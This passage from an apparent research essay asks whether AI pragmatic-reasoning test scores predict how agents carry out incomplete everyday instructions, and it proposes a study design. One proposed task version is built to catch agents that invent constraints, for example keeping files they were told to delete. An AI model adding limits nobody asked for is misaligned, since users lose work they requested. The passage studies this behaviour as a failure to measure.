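The wording of a pragmatic test makes it clear that there is something to interpret. A question such as "What did the father want to convey?" implies that the answer might not be obvious, and the list of options usually contains the right reading. With an instruction such as "Delete the old documents", the agent has to notice without a prompt that "old" needs interpreting, while it also searches folders and keeps track of the task. A model could therefore score very well on pragmatic tests but rarely notice when a real instruction needs interpreting.

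Several results fit this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the car wash question when Jo's prompt made it state the task first, and the agents of Liu and colleagues met more requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence. Hota and Jokinen, who told chatbots what kind of response a remark called for, warn that their experiment tested this prompting and not the models' unaided inference. In all three studies, the extra text helped point the models to the inference they needed to make, as a test question does.

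Theory-of-mind researchers distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to what they do (*DialToM*, 2026). For example, a model might correctly predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again, and then fail to play paper. *Position* (2024) tested models in simple games and found that they could be good at either ability and poor at the other. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM*, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of questions about others' beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks that depended on such beliefs. OpenAI's o3 answered 52.5% of the questions correctly and completed 5.0% of the tasks.

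This gap doesn't by itself show that question scores are poor predictors of task scores. Both models scored about a tenth as high on tasks as on questions. If that ratio held for every model, question scores would predict even very low task scores perfectly. The gap means that a score of 63% on a test can't be read as 63% in use, but only a comparison across models can show whether those that score higher on questions also complete more tasks. Completing a task also takes planning and coordination, which a question about beliefs doesn't test.

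A model also can't use pragmatic skill to infer constraints that the speaker doesn't know about, such as the one about customers who have already paid. Scores on a benchmark with many such constraints should correlate only weakly with pragmatic test scores, even if the pragmatic tests are perfectly valid.

### A study that could decide

A decisive study would give the same models a pragmatic test and a set of everyday tasks, and vary whether the model gets any warning that the instruction is incomplete. The pragmatic test should have at least 200 new items, some of them from real dialogue. Each remark should appear in one context where the speaker means more than the literal words and in another where the speaker doesn't.

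Each task would come in three versions. For "Delete the old documents", they could be:

- The folder contains an old file that a current project still uses, and the instruction doesn't mention it.
- No current project uses any of the old files, so the agent should delete them all.
- The folder contains the file, and the instruction says to keep anything that a current project uses.

The second version catches agents that invent constraints, and the third shows whether an agent can do the work at all. Liu and colleagues include a fully stated version of each task, and Li, Zhang and colleagues built pairs in which a small edit removes the constraint, but neither group tested its models' pragmatic ability. The researchers should also separate constraints that the speaker meant, would endorse if asked, or doesn't know about. Pragmatic scores should predict performance best on the first kind and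 worst on the last. If they predicted all three equally well, general ability would be the likelier explanation.

The researchers would run the first version in three ways to measure the effect of the test question. The agent would get only the instruction, get it with a note that users sometimes leave things out, or answer a question about what the user wants before starting. The researchers should also try the note and the question with the second version, because a warning may make an agent keep files that it should delete.

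The main analysis could use this equation, with the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ estimated from all but one family of models and then tested on the family left out:

score with constraints unstated = a + b₁ × general ability + b₂ × score with everything stated + b₃ × pragmatic score

If the pragmatic score improves predictions for the unseen families even when the agent gets no warning, there is a good case for using pragmatic tests to choose assistants. If it helps only when there is a note or a question, the tests measure an ability that agents have but don't use unprompted. If it never helps, either the tests predict nothing beyond what general ability already predicts or the study was too small to tell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with these two controls, the researchers would need nearly 90 independent models, compared with about 30 for a partial correlation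 of 0.5.

Few teams can run 90 agents, so a training experiment may be more practical. Researchers could make two copies of each of several base models, then train one copy on a wide range of pragmatic problems and the other on an equal amount of unrelated reasoning. Both copies would have the same size and pretraining, which removes most of the confounding with general ability. If the first copy keeps the project file more often, without also keeping files that it should delete, then learning to interpret remarks has improved how the model carries out instructions.
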